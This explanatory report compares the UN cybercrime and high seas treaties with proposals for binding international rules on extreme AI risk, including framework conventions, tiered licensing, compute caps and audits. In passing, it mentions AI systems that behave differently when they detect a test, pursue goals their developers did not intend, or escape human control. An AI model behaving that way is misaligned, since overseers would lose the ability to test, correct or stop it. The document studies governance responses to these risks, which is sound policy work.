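# What the cybercrime and high seas treaties show about negotiating binding rules on extreme AI risks

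## The two treaties and the AI agreement they are compared with

In the first half of the 2020s, governments concluded two global treaties, the UN Convention against Cybercrime and the UN agreement on marine life beyond national jurisdiction. The cybercrime treaty, or Hanoi Convention, commits states to outlaw a list of computer crimes and to share electronic evidence. The high seas treaty, or BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), commits them to protect life in the parts of the ocean that no country controls. Relations between the major powers were bad throughout the negotiations. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, four days before the cybercrime committee's first negotiating session and in the middle of the high seas talks.

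The two treaties are useful comparisons for artificial intelligence because the major powers concluded them while they were hostile to one another. Some researchers, officials and campaigners want a binding international agreement on the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and a common objection is that this hostility rules one out. Whether the same could happen with AI depends on what states promised in the two treaties and how many have since accepted those promises as law.

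### How states make a UN treaty

A UN treaty usually begins with a **mandate**, a General Assembly resolution to hold negotiations on a particular subject. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. The resolution also creates the negotiating body. For cybercrime this was an "ad hoc committee", which the Assembly set up by resolution 74/247 on 27 December 2019, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. For the high seas it was an intergovernmental conference. In both bodies, every state could attend, a chair or president ran the meetings, and delegates met for a few weeks at a time over several years. Campaign groups, companies and academics could attend as observers but could not vote.

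Between sessions, the chair and the UN staff turn the states' proposals into a draft. Delegates then work through it article by article. Disputed wording stays in square brackets until one side gives way or the negotiators drop the passage.

**Adoption** is the formal act that settles the form and content of a treaty's text, according to the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*. It does not oblige any state to obey the treaty, even the states that voted for it.

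The next step is **signature**, which shows that a state will start its domestic process for accepting the treaty, as a UN legal official told Climate Home News shortly before governments signed the Paris climate agreement. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must also avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to do what the treaty requires.

A state commits itself legally by **ratification**. It completes whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a document with the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Benefits of becoming party to the BBNJ Agreement* describes this deposit as the step that expresses consent at the international level. A state that missed the signing period can "accede" instead, with the same legal effect. When ratifying or acceding, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement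 that it does not accept some provision, unless the treaty forbids it.

A treaty takes effect only after the number of states specified in its text have ratified it. This is called **entry into force**. From then on, the treaty binds its parties, meaning the states that have ratified it and, where the treaty allows, bodies such as the European Union. The parties meet regularly in a **conference of the parties**, which decides how to carry out the treaty.

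South Africa has signed the high seas treaty but will probably have no vote when the first conference opens in January 2027, because it has not ratified, Walters (2026) reports in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*. Its environment minister signed the treaty in June 2025 and urged other governments to ratify quickly. Ratification also takes effect only after a wait. Canada deposited its ratification on 23 September 2026 and the treaty began to bind it on 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's public register of treaties. With the same 30-day wait, a state that wants to vote on opening day has to deposit its ratification by about 12 December.

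### Consensus and voting

Negotiators can adopt a text by vote or by consensus. Under the usual UN rule, a vote on a matter of substance requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, and abstentions do not count. For consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted.

Consensus means only that no state formally objected, so a treaty can be adopted by consensus even if some governments disagree with it. A government that dislikes a text may keep quiet because blocking it would annoy too many friendly governments, or because it does not intend to ratify the treaty anyway. Russia did not block the high seas treaty when the conference adopted it by consensus in June 2023, but its delegate then dissociated his government from that consensus.

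When negotiating rules allow no vote, each state holds a veto and the most reluctant one can set the terms. The cybercrime and high seas negotiations both allowed a two-thirds majority to decide once delegates had exhausted every effort at consensus. The possibility of a vote gives a lone objector a reason to bargain, because blocking consensus may only lead to a vote it will lose. The coalitions that formed under these rules differed greatly between the two treaties.

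The same question of whether to decide by consensus or by vote comes up again once a treaty is in force. When China ratified the high seas treaty in December 2025, it attached a declaration recalling that the conference of the parties must "make every effort" to decide by consensus. The declaration, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, does not mention that the treaty paragraph China cited also allows a two-thirds vote if those efforts fail.

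A majority can adopt a treaty by vote over a minority's objections, but it cannot make an unwilling state ratify it. This limit matters for any comparison with AI. If the states whose conduct the treaty is meant to change are outvoted and don't ratify, the majority gains little beyond an agreed text.

### What the cybercrime treaty requires

An international treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, already existed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted it in November 2001, and states from other regions can join. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* calls the convention the most comprehensive and widely accepted binding instrument in the field. Russia pushed for a separate UN treaty, as Propp (2026) recounts in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, and its first proposals alarmed both civil society and large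 technology companies.

The adopted cybercrime treaty requires its parties to make certain acts crimes under their own law, including breaking into computer systems, interfering with data, online fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. They must also give their police and courts powers to investigate these acts, such as the power to order a company to preserve data before someone deletes it. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office and the treaty's secretariat, says these powers adapt traditional methods of investigation to digital technology and that the treaty includes human rights safeguards.

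The cybercrime treaty's broadest duty is to cooperate: parties must help one another obtain electronic evidence for crimes well beyond hacking. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes the treaty as the first global framework for electronic evidence in all serious offences. The treaty defines a serious crime as one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Police investigating a kidnapping would therefore have a legal route to request a suspect's messages from a server in another country, even though no computer crime took place. Critics worry about this breadth because governments differ on what deserves four years in prison.

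Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the cybercrime convention at a ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. The United Nations ranks the turnout among the largest in a decade for a treaty's opening for signature. Germany signed in June 2026, Canada in July, and the Netherlands, Indonesia, India and Norway within a few days of one another in late September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States has not signed, but Propp put the total at 96 on 4 December 2026.

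The cybercrime treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three, from Qatar in February 2026 and from Azerbaijan and Viet Nam in April. No state has ratified it since then, although the first ratification came little more than three months after the treaty opened for signature, slightly faster than for the high seas treaty. Some of the delay is ordinary, because national ratification procedures are slow, as Propp notes, and a treaty on criminal law can require a parliament to rewrite parts of the penal code first. Even Russia, the treaty's original sponsor, had not ratified it when Meduza reported, in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, that the government would send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

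The three ratifications are also partial. All three states refused the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, according to the reservations in the Dutch Treaty Database. Qatar also rejected Articles 14, 15 and 16, which deal with child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It cited conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. A state can therefore count towards the 40 without accepting the articles on some of the treaty's central offences.

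Governments also have not agreed on rules of procedure for the future conference of the parties. The ad hoc committee tried in January 2026 and failed, mainly over the role of non-governmental groups, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Some governments are meanwhile proposing a protocol, which is a later agreement attached to a treaty and binding only on the states that join it. The UN has scheduled a meeting on that idea for January 2027.

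### What the high seas treaty requires

The high seas treaty is an agreement under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which divides the ocean into zones and gives coastal states rights in those near their shores. Nearly two-thirds of the ocean's surface lies beyond these coastal zones. Separate bodies regulated fishing, shipping and seabed mining there, but no treaty gave states a general way to protect the wildlife.

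allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026) describes the four main parts of the high seas treaty. The best-known part lets parties propose, consult on and monitor protected areas in international waters. The conference of the parties can also adopt emergency measures when an event or activity threatens serious or irreversible harm to marine life.

Another part of the treaty covers environmental impact assessments. If a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harm to the marine environment in those waters, the state that controls the activity must assess its likely effects before it goes ahead. The same state then decides whether to allow it. Other parties can comment and raise concerns, and the treaty's scientific body can make recommendations, but neither can forbid the activity. Mandatory safety testing modelled on these rules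 would require a state to examine a project and publish the findings, but would still let a state with an interest in the project approve it.

Much of the argument between richer and poorer states was about the part on marine genetic resources. It covers biological material from sea creatures that may be useful for medicines, cosmetics or food, and digital records of its genetic sequences. Parties must share the benefits, including samples, research data and eventually money. The remaining part deals with training, funding and the transfer of marine technology to developing countries, so that they can take part in the work covered by the other parts.

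The high seas treaty forbids reservations except where it expressly permits them. States have mostly used one narrow exception, which lets a new party decline to apply the benefit-sharing rules to genetic material that researchers collected before the treaty bound that party. China, Japan, Mexico and Ireland all did so, according to their entries in the Dutch Treaty Database. None of them could have excluded whole substantive articles the way Qatar did with the cybercrime treaty.

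The high seas treaty opened for signature in September 2023 and had 145 signatories when the period closed two years later. Palau was the first to ratify it, in January 2024. Sierra Leone and Morocco brought the total above the required 60 on 19 September 2025, according to IDDRI's *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later. IISD (2026), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, counted 83 parties on that day. China, Japan and Brazil had all joined within one week in December 2025.

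Six more states, including Germany, Canada and Australia, deposited their ratifications during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, bringing the number of parties to 100. Nigeria joined on 24 November. The High Seas Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, announced the figure of 100 in *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). It expects the first conference to work on institutions and operating rules before protected areas. The conference meets in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027, so the treaty has not yet protected any part of the sea.

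The United States signed the high seas treaty on the first day it was open for signature, and President Biden sent it to the Senate in December 2024. Approval requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate still had not approved the treaty a year later, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The High Seas Treaty Takes Effect in January*.

| Stage | Cybercrime treaty | High seas treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 27 December 2019 | 24 December 2017, after preparatory talks dating from the mid-2000s |
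| Negotiating sessions | February 2022 to August 2024 | September 2018 to March 2023 |
| Adoption | 24 December 2024, General Assembly, without a vote | 19 June 2023, negotiating conference, by consensus |
| Opening for signature | 25 October 2025, Hanoi | 20 September 2023, New York |
| Close of signature | 31 December 2026 | 20 September 2025 |
| First ratification | Qatar, 4 February 2026 | Palau, 22 January 2024 |
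| Ratifications needed | 40, then a wait of 90 days | 60, then a wait of 120 days |
| Entry into force | Not yet | 17 January 2026 |
| First conference of the parties | No date | 11–22 January 2027 |
| Latest count | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications (4 December 2026) | 145 signatories, more than 100 parties (26 November 2026) |

Neither treaty currently binds both the United States and China. The high seas treaty binds China but not the United States, and the cybercrime treaty, which China has signed, does not yet bind anyone. This matters because companies in those two countries build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time.

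### Extreme AI risk and the rules proposed for it

Extreme AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or malfunction. Misuse is when people do harm that AI makes possible, such as using a model to design a pathogen. Malfunction is when a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. The term excludes many real problems, including biased decisions, lost jobs and fraudulent videos. Governments may want treaties on those too, but they would involve other states and industries.

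Proposals for binding rules on extreme AI risk mostly take one of three forms. Some would limit training, the process by which a developer builds a model from data, usually by capping the computing power that anyone may use for it. A cap is attractive because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in large buildings, which inspectors might count. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed cap goes out of date. Other proposals would introduce mandatory testing, in which a developer must show, perhaps to outside examiners, that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities or has adequate safeguards before releasing it or training a stronger one. This requires tests that reveal what a model can do, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The most restrictive proposals would prohibit some systems outright,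 such as AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas, or AI that designs its own successors without human supervision. Negotiators would have to define in legal language something that nobody has yet built. All three forms also need verification, the means by which parties check whether the others are keeping the agreement.

No global treaty on extreme AI risk exists, and no UN body has a mandate to negotiate one. Such an agreement has not reached the first of the stages described above. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, which states outside Europe can join, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what developers may build. AI has also come up in the talks on a cybercrime protocol, as a tool for criminals. Anjum and Abdalla report, for instance, that China's proposal would outlaw deliberately spreading false information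 with AI.

Researchers disagree about whether governments should negotiate a binding AI treaty and which states should take part. Some argue for a universal framework treaty, in which all states first accept general duties and common institutions and leave the detailed rules to later agreements. Others argue that the leading AI powers should agree among themselves first, because they have most of the technology and could act sooner than 193 governments, and that other states should join afterwards. A third view is that governments should not attempt a global AI treaty now, because the result would probably be too weak to reduce the danger or would itself do harm.

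## The view that AI needs a universal framework treaty

Supporters of a universal treaty argue that no country can protect itself from extreme AI risk by regulating only its own companies. If someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen, the disease can spread to countries that ban such models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly warned in September 2026 that a voluntary pause in AI development does not solve the problem if only some developers observe it and nobody can verify it.

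Supporters also argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026).

Wide participation also has a practical purpose, because governments often reject rules they had no part in writing. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, give the Budapest Convention as an example. Brazil declined to sign until 2022 and India never signed, partly because neither took part in the negotiations. India did sign the UN's cybercrime treaty, which it had helped to negotiate. If countries stayed out of an AI treaty for the same reason, a developer that disliked the treaty's rules could move to one of those countries.

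Because 193 governments do not agree on what the rules should be, supporters propose starting with a **framework convention**, a treaty that leaves the details to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. They made general promises in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and set limits on particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol less than three years later.

### Why Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention

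José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI compare a framework convention with what they call the piecemeal approach, in which states write a detailed treaty on one AI problem and provide no procedure for further agreements.

A framework convention normally states its objectives, imposes broad duties and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Even vague duties bind from the day the treaty enters into force. A state must also fulfil them whatever the other parties do, which a government racing a rival may find hard to promise.

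Villalobos and Maas think the political split over AI could produce two rival treaties if current trends continue. The United States and its allies might agree on a model safety treaty with obligations light enough to preserve their lead. China might then bring together developing countries that felt excluded, in a treaty with strong duties to share AI's benefits and strict measures against its risks. A framework convention could include both groups, because it could set general duties on safety and benefit-sharing without yet settling how demanding either would be. A protocol on safety and model evaluation could follow. They cite the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a Cold War precedent.

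Supporters of a framework treaty also argue that it would let governments wait for better evidence before writing each protocol. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows enough about its effects to write good rules, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. If governments rushed to write a detailed treaty, they could lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are very difficult to amend.

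A framework also commits governments to a forum for later talks. Once a conference of the parties exists, powerful states are less free to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue, and smaller states keep a seat. Governments that want to go further can still pass stricter laws at home, because the treaty's general duties set only a minimum.

### The drawbacks they concede

Villalobos and Maas accept that this vagueness could also make the treaty ineffective, because some governments would do the minimum and put off urgent measures. The 1992 climate convention lacked concrete duties, and some researchers think this partly explains why emissions cuts came so late. Delay could be worse with AI, because its harms may arrive sooner than those of climate change or be harder to repair.

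Protocols can take a very long time. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The biodiversity convention's Cartagena and Nagoya protocols took effect 10 and 21 years after it. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, taking effect about four months after its framework convention. One reason for the delays, according to the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, is that governments resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, and they are usually still deadlocked when they start on the protocols.

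A state may also ratify the convention and then refuse the protocols that would burden it. A weak treaty could give the false impression that governments have AI under control and so draw effort away from better solutions.

To reduce these problems, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that sets detailed rules where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed this pattern, with detailed rules on moving waste across borders and a later protocol on liability. An AI convention could itself prohibit certain highly advanced systems, such as those that plan over long periods, may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or are very easy to misuse. An international body would check compliance from the start. If governments would not accept full verification, the treaty could set up a basic system that the conference of the parties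 could later strengthen without a new protocol.

The convention would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. To encourage states to join and comply, it could give access to markets or some of AI's benefits only to those that follow the rules. Similarly, under the nuclear non-proliferation regime, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

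The hybrid depends on how much states already agree, and there is little evidence that they agree about extreme risk. Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. A government can support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and still reject a ban on systems that plan. Governments may also find such a ban harder to accept now than when Villalobos and Maas proposed it. AI systems already write code and act online with less and less human oversight, as Guterres told governments in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A ban on planning could therefore cover products that companies already sell.

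### The Centre for International Governance Innovation's proposal

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a treaty might contain. The proposal was written at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

Their short convention would commit states to three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. It would also state principles and create a conference of the parties. To help governments agree quickly, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving other institutions to protocols. They sketch nine possible ones, on subjects that include access to AI tools, military use and the concentration of power.

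Villalobos and Maas would put the firmest rules in the convention itself, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues would put them in a protocol on global public safety and security. They want governments to negotiate this protocol early because catastrophic harm could come within a few years. They also expect agreement on safety to be somewhat easier than on other subjects, since every society has an interest in avoiding mass death.

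Under the safety protocol, a state could not allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to the world. It would have to enforce common standards on developers and on the companies that supply computing power, and let international monitors check relevant facilities. The restrictions on each system would depend on its risk:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
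|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common international restrictions; each country may regulate as it wishes |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common global standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control methods exist |

To get a tier 2 licence, a developer might have to pass an outside safety evaluation and show that hackers could not steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Tier 3 moves development into one laboratory so that companies and countries are not tempted to neglect safety precautions as they compete.

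A council would make the political decisions, including how much risk to tolerate in each tier. A scientific commission would assess the risks of different models, an agency would set licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. If scientists could not agree on how dangerous a model was, regulators would act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. As an example of a risk limit in another industry, Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

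The tiers are meant to suit different rates of progress. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few or no systems would need the joint laboratory. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, many of the most advanced systems would move there, and even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models possible.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs an arguably unprecedented degree of cooperation. When they wrote, many of the technologies for detecting and measuring the use of computing power worldwide were not ready, and researchers still had to develop reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. They also ask whether anyone can adequately assure the safety of a technology without precedent. They cite the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union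 recognised the risks of advanced AI, as evidence that rivals can find common ground.

Supporters of a universal framework treaty would let a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first, as long as it eventually applied everywhere. This is close to the view that the leading AI powers should agree among themselves first. The main difference is that the core group would work inside a convention whose principles other countries had helped to write.

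### What the UN has done so far

The UN has created two bodies that could prepare for a framework treaty. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly then decided how they would work in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, so they can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which policy to adopt. In 2026 the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, caused either by malicious use or by the system itself, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

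The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He also noted that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, even though armed forces now use the same models and chips.

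Guterres later said that the Dialogue was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the participating countries, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Political interest has also grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

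On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management". He asked for it within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice.

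Guterres's list resembles the work of CIGI's proposed commission and agency, but it contains no limit on training and no ban on any kind of system. His wording also leaves open whether the framework would be a treaty or a voluntary arrangement. He was more definite about lethal autonomous weapons, repeating his call the next day for a "legally binding instrument" on them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

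One year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The cybercrime and high seas treaties each took about five years to go from a General Assembly mandate to an adopted text, and AI talks have no mandate yet. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments for a treaty.

### What the two treaties could show

Supporters of a universal AI treaty can point out that every state was free to join the negotiations that produced both UN treaties, which took place while the major powers were hostile to each other. The high seas treaty also combined conservation with benefits for poorer countries, much as CIGI's proposed convention would combine safety with a share of AI's gains.

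The high seas treaty is a later addition to a broad agreement, the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Villalobos and Maas note that most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, but that some "implementation agreements" also admit non-parties. The high seas treaty is one of these, so the United States could sign it without having joined the 1982 convention. An AI safety protocol with the same rule could admit a major AI power that had rejected the framework treaty. But governments adopted the high seas treaty 41 years after the convention, which is a poor precedent for a danger that could arrive within a few years.

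The case for a framework would be weaker if governments left the disputed parts of the two treaties unsettled, or settled them too late to matter. The first conference of the parties to the high seas treaty and the UN talks on a cybercrime protocol, both in January 2027, will provide some early evidence. The case would also be weaker if wide participation regularly required duties so weak that states could join without changing what they do.

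The strongest evidence against this view would be that powerful states accept general duties and then refuse the protocols that restrict them. In CIGI's plan, almost everything that would stop a company from building a dangerous system is in the safety protocol. If the United States and China joined the convention but not that protocol, its limits would not apply to most of the world's frontier AI developers.

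## The view that the leading AI powers should agree first

Supporters of a great-power agreement want the United States and China, perhaps with a few allies, to agree on the main limits on frontier AI before bringing in everyone else.

Neither the United States nor China can safely stop AI development alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country might need a couple of years. A deal between the two would therefore give them time to recruit others. A treaty among only the other 191 UN members would not provide that time, because the United States and China would continue development.

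Supporters take arms control as their model because it has produced precise limits between governments that expected each other to cheat. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the START treaty of 1991, each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. They did not need the approval of countries without nuclear weapons.

The two powers also led the drafting of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations, and other governments then negotiated changes. The treaty now has 191 parties. Supporters want AI talks to follow the same order, although this may not be quick. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, longer than either of the two UN treaties took.

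### Why large treaties often ask for little

Most states obey most treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is because most treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. Some other scholars have taken the high compliance as a sign that treaties work.

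A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because each state can gain more by breaking them while the others comply, so deterring violations takes harsher punishment. Governments rarely agree to harsh punishments, so they usually settle for shallow duties.

Membership also affects depth. Suppose that ten countries would each cut a pollutant by 50% and ten others would cut it by only 5%. If every country emits 100 tonnes, a treaty that requires all 20 to cut by 5% removes 100 tonnes, while one that requires only the ten willing countries to cut by 50% removes 500. Downs and colleagues suggested that negotiators could get deeper cooperation by leaving out states that would often want to break the rules.

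The high seas treaty fits this pattern because it has many parties but still lets them approve their own projects after an environmental assessment. But negotiators have sometimes secured both wide membership and strict rules. The Montreal Protocol required deep cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined. Its parties restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

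The trade-off supports a US-China deal less than it first appears to, because it favours a small group of willing states, and the United States and China are essential whether or not they are willing. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. A treaty between two reluctant powers could be as shallow as one among 193 states. Its advantage is that two governments would have fewer interests to reconcile.

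### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted such an agreement. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until developers can do so safely. The researchers think this could take decades.

The draft creates a coalition that aims to include every country. An Executive Council governs it, initially with only the United States and China as members. The council decides by consensus, so either country can block a new measure. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The council may invite other parties to join its debates, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues model the council on the board of governors that oversees nuclear inspections under the NPT, though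 that board has 35 members.

The main limit is on training. It depends on the number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated as FLOP) that computers perform to produce a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer must report the run in advance and use only approved techniques, and US and Chinese inspectors must both consent |
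| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |

Some companies had already passed the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but the draft sets a tighter limit of 10²³ operations on training them further.

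The coalition would also track down the world's AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret attempt to train a prohibited model would be very slow. But they would pass 10²² in little more than a week, so a small group could still evade the reporting rule.

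Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, within about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

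Countries that joined would get benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would deny holdouts AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the coalition could impose economic sanctions on them. Members would also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence projects in those countries. If sanctions failed, members could try other ways of disrupting those projects. The NPT is less demanding because it forbids its parties to help another country build a bomb but does not require them to help prevent it.

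Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China regards it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. They propose a staged approach, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They judged that the draft would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances made during a delay could undermine it. If someone trained an AI that could do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control the use of existing models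 as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive inspections.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous projects

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, which would let large training runs go ahead unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Developers that exceeded a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

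This treaty uses the computing threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Domestic rules have been more permissive. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶.

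Researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite say regulators would have to keep changing the number as methods improved, perhaps as often as every couple of months. It is hard to imagine 193 governments doing that at an annual conference that tries to decide by consensus. They would have to delegate the job to a technical body, as the 2025 draft does, and trust it to restrict their own companies.

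A conditional treaty would be easier for governments to accept than a ban, because a developer that passed its audits could continue its work. But the tests are not yet good enough for a treaty to depend on. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might do harm. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about whether auditors should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. The first rule would probably let some dangerous models through, while the second could in practice turn the treaty into a ban.

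Scher and colleagues say they too would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing power goes into it. They chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

The network of institutes also lacks a Chinese member. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes only in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would have to accept that foreign institutes could pause its companies' projects, and the other countries would have to trust a Chinese institute.

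### How the limits would end

Governments may hesitate to accept a limit on AI if they cannot tell how it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight earlier arrangements, including START, the NPT and the Paris Agreement. None specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end, and they mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

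Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, while some less advanced countries have stayed out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap and the parties would have to approve them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

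A party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the parties could be free of the cap before the data centre was finished.

This design reverses the order of a framework convention such as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Finke would apply the restrictions from the first day and settle the conditions for relaxing them later. Parties could then spend years arguing over the details while AI development remained restricted.

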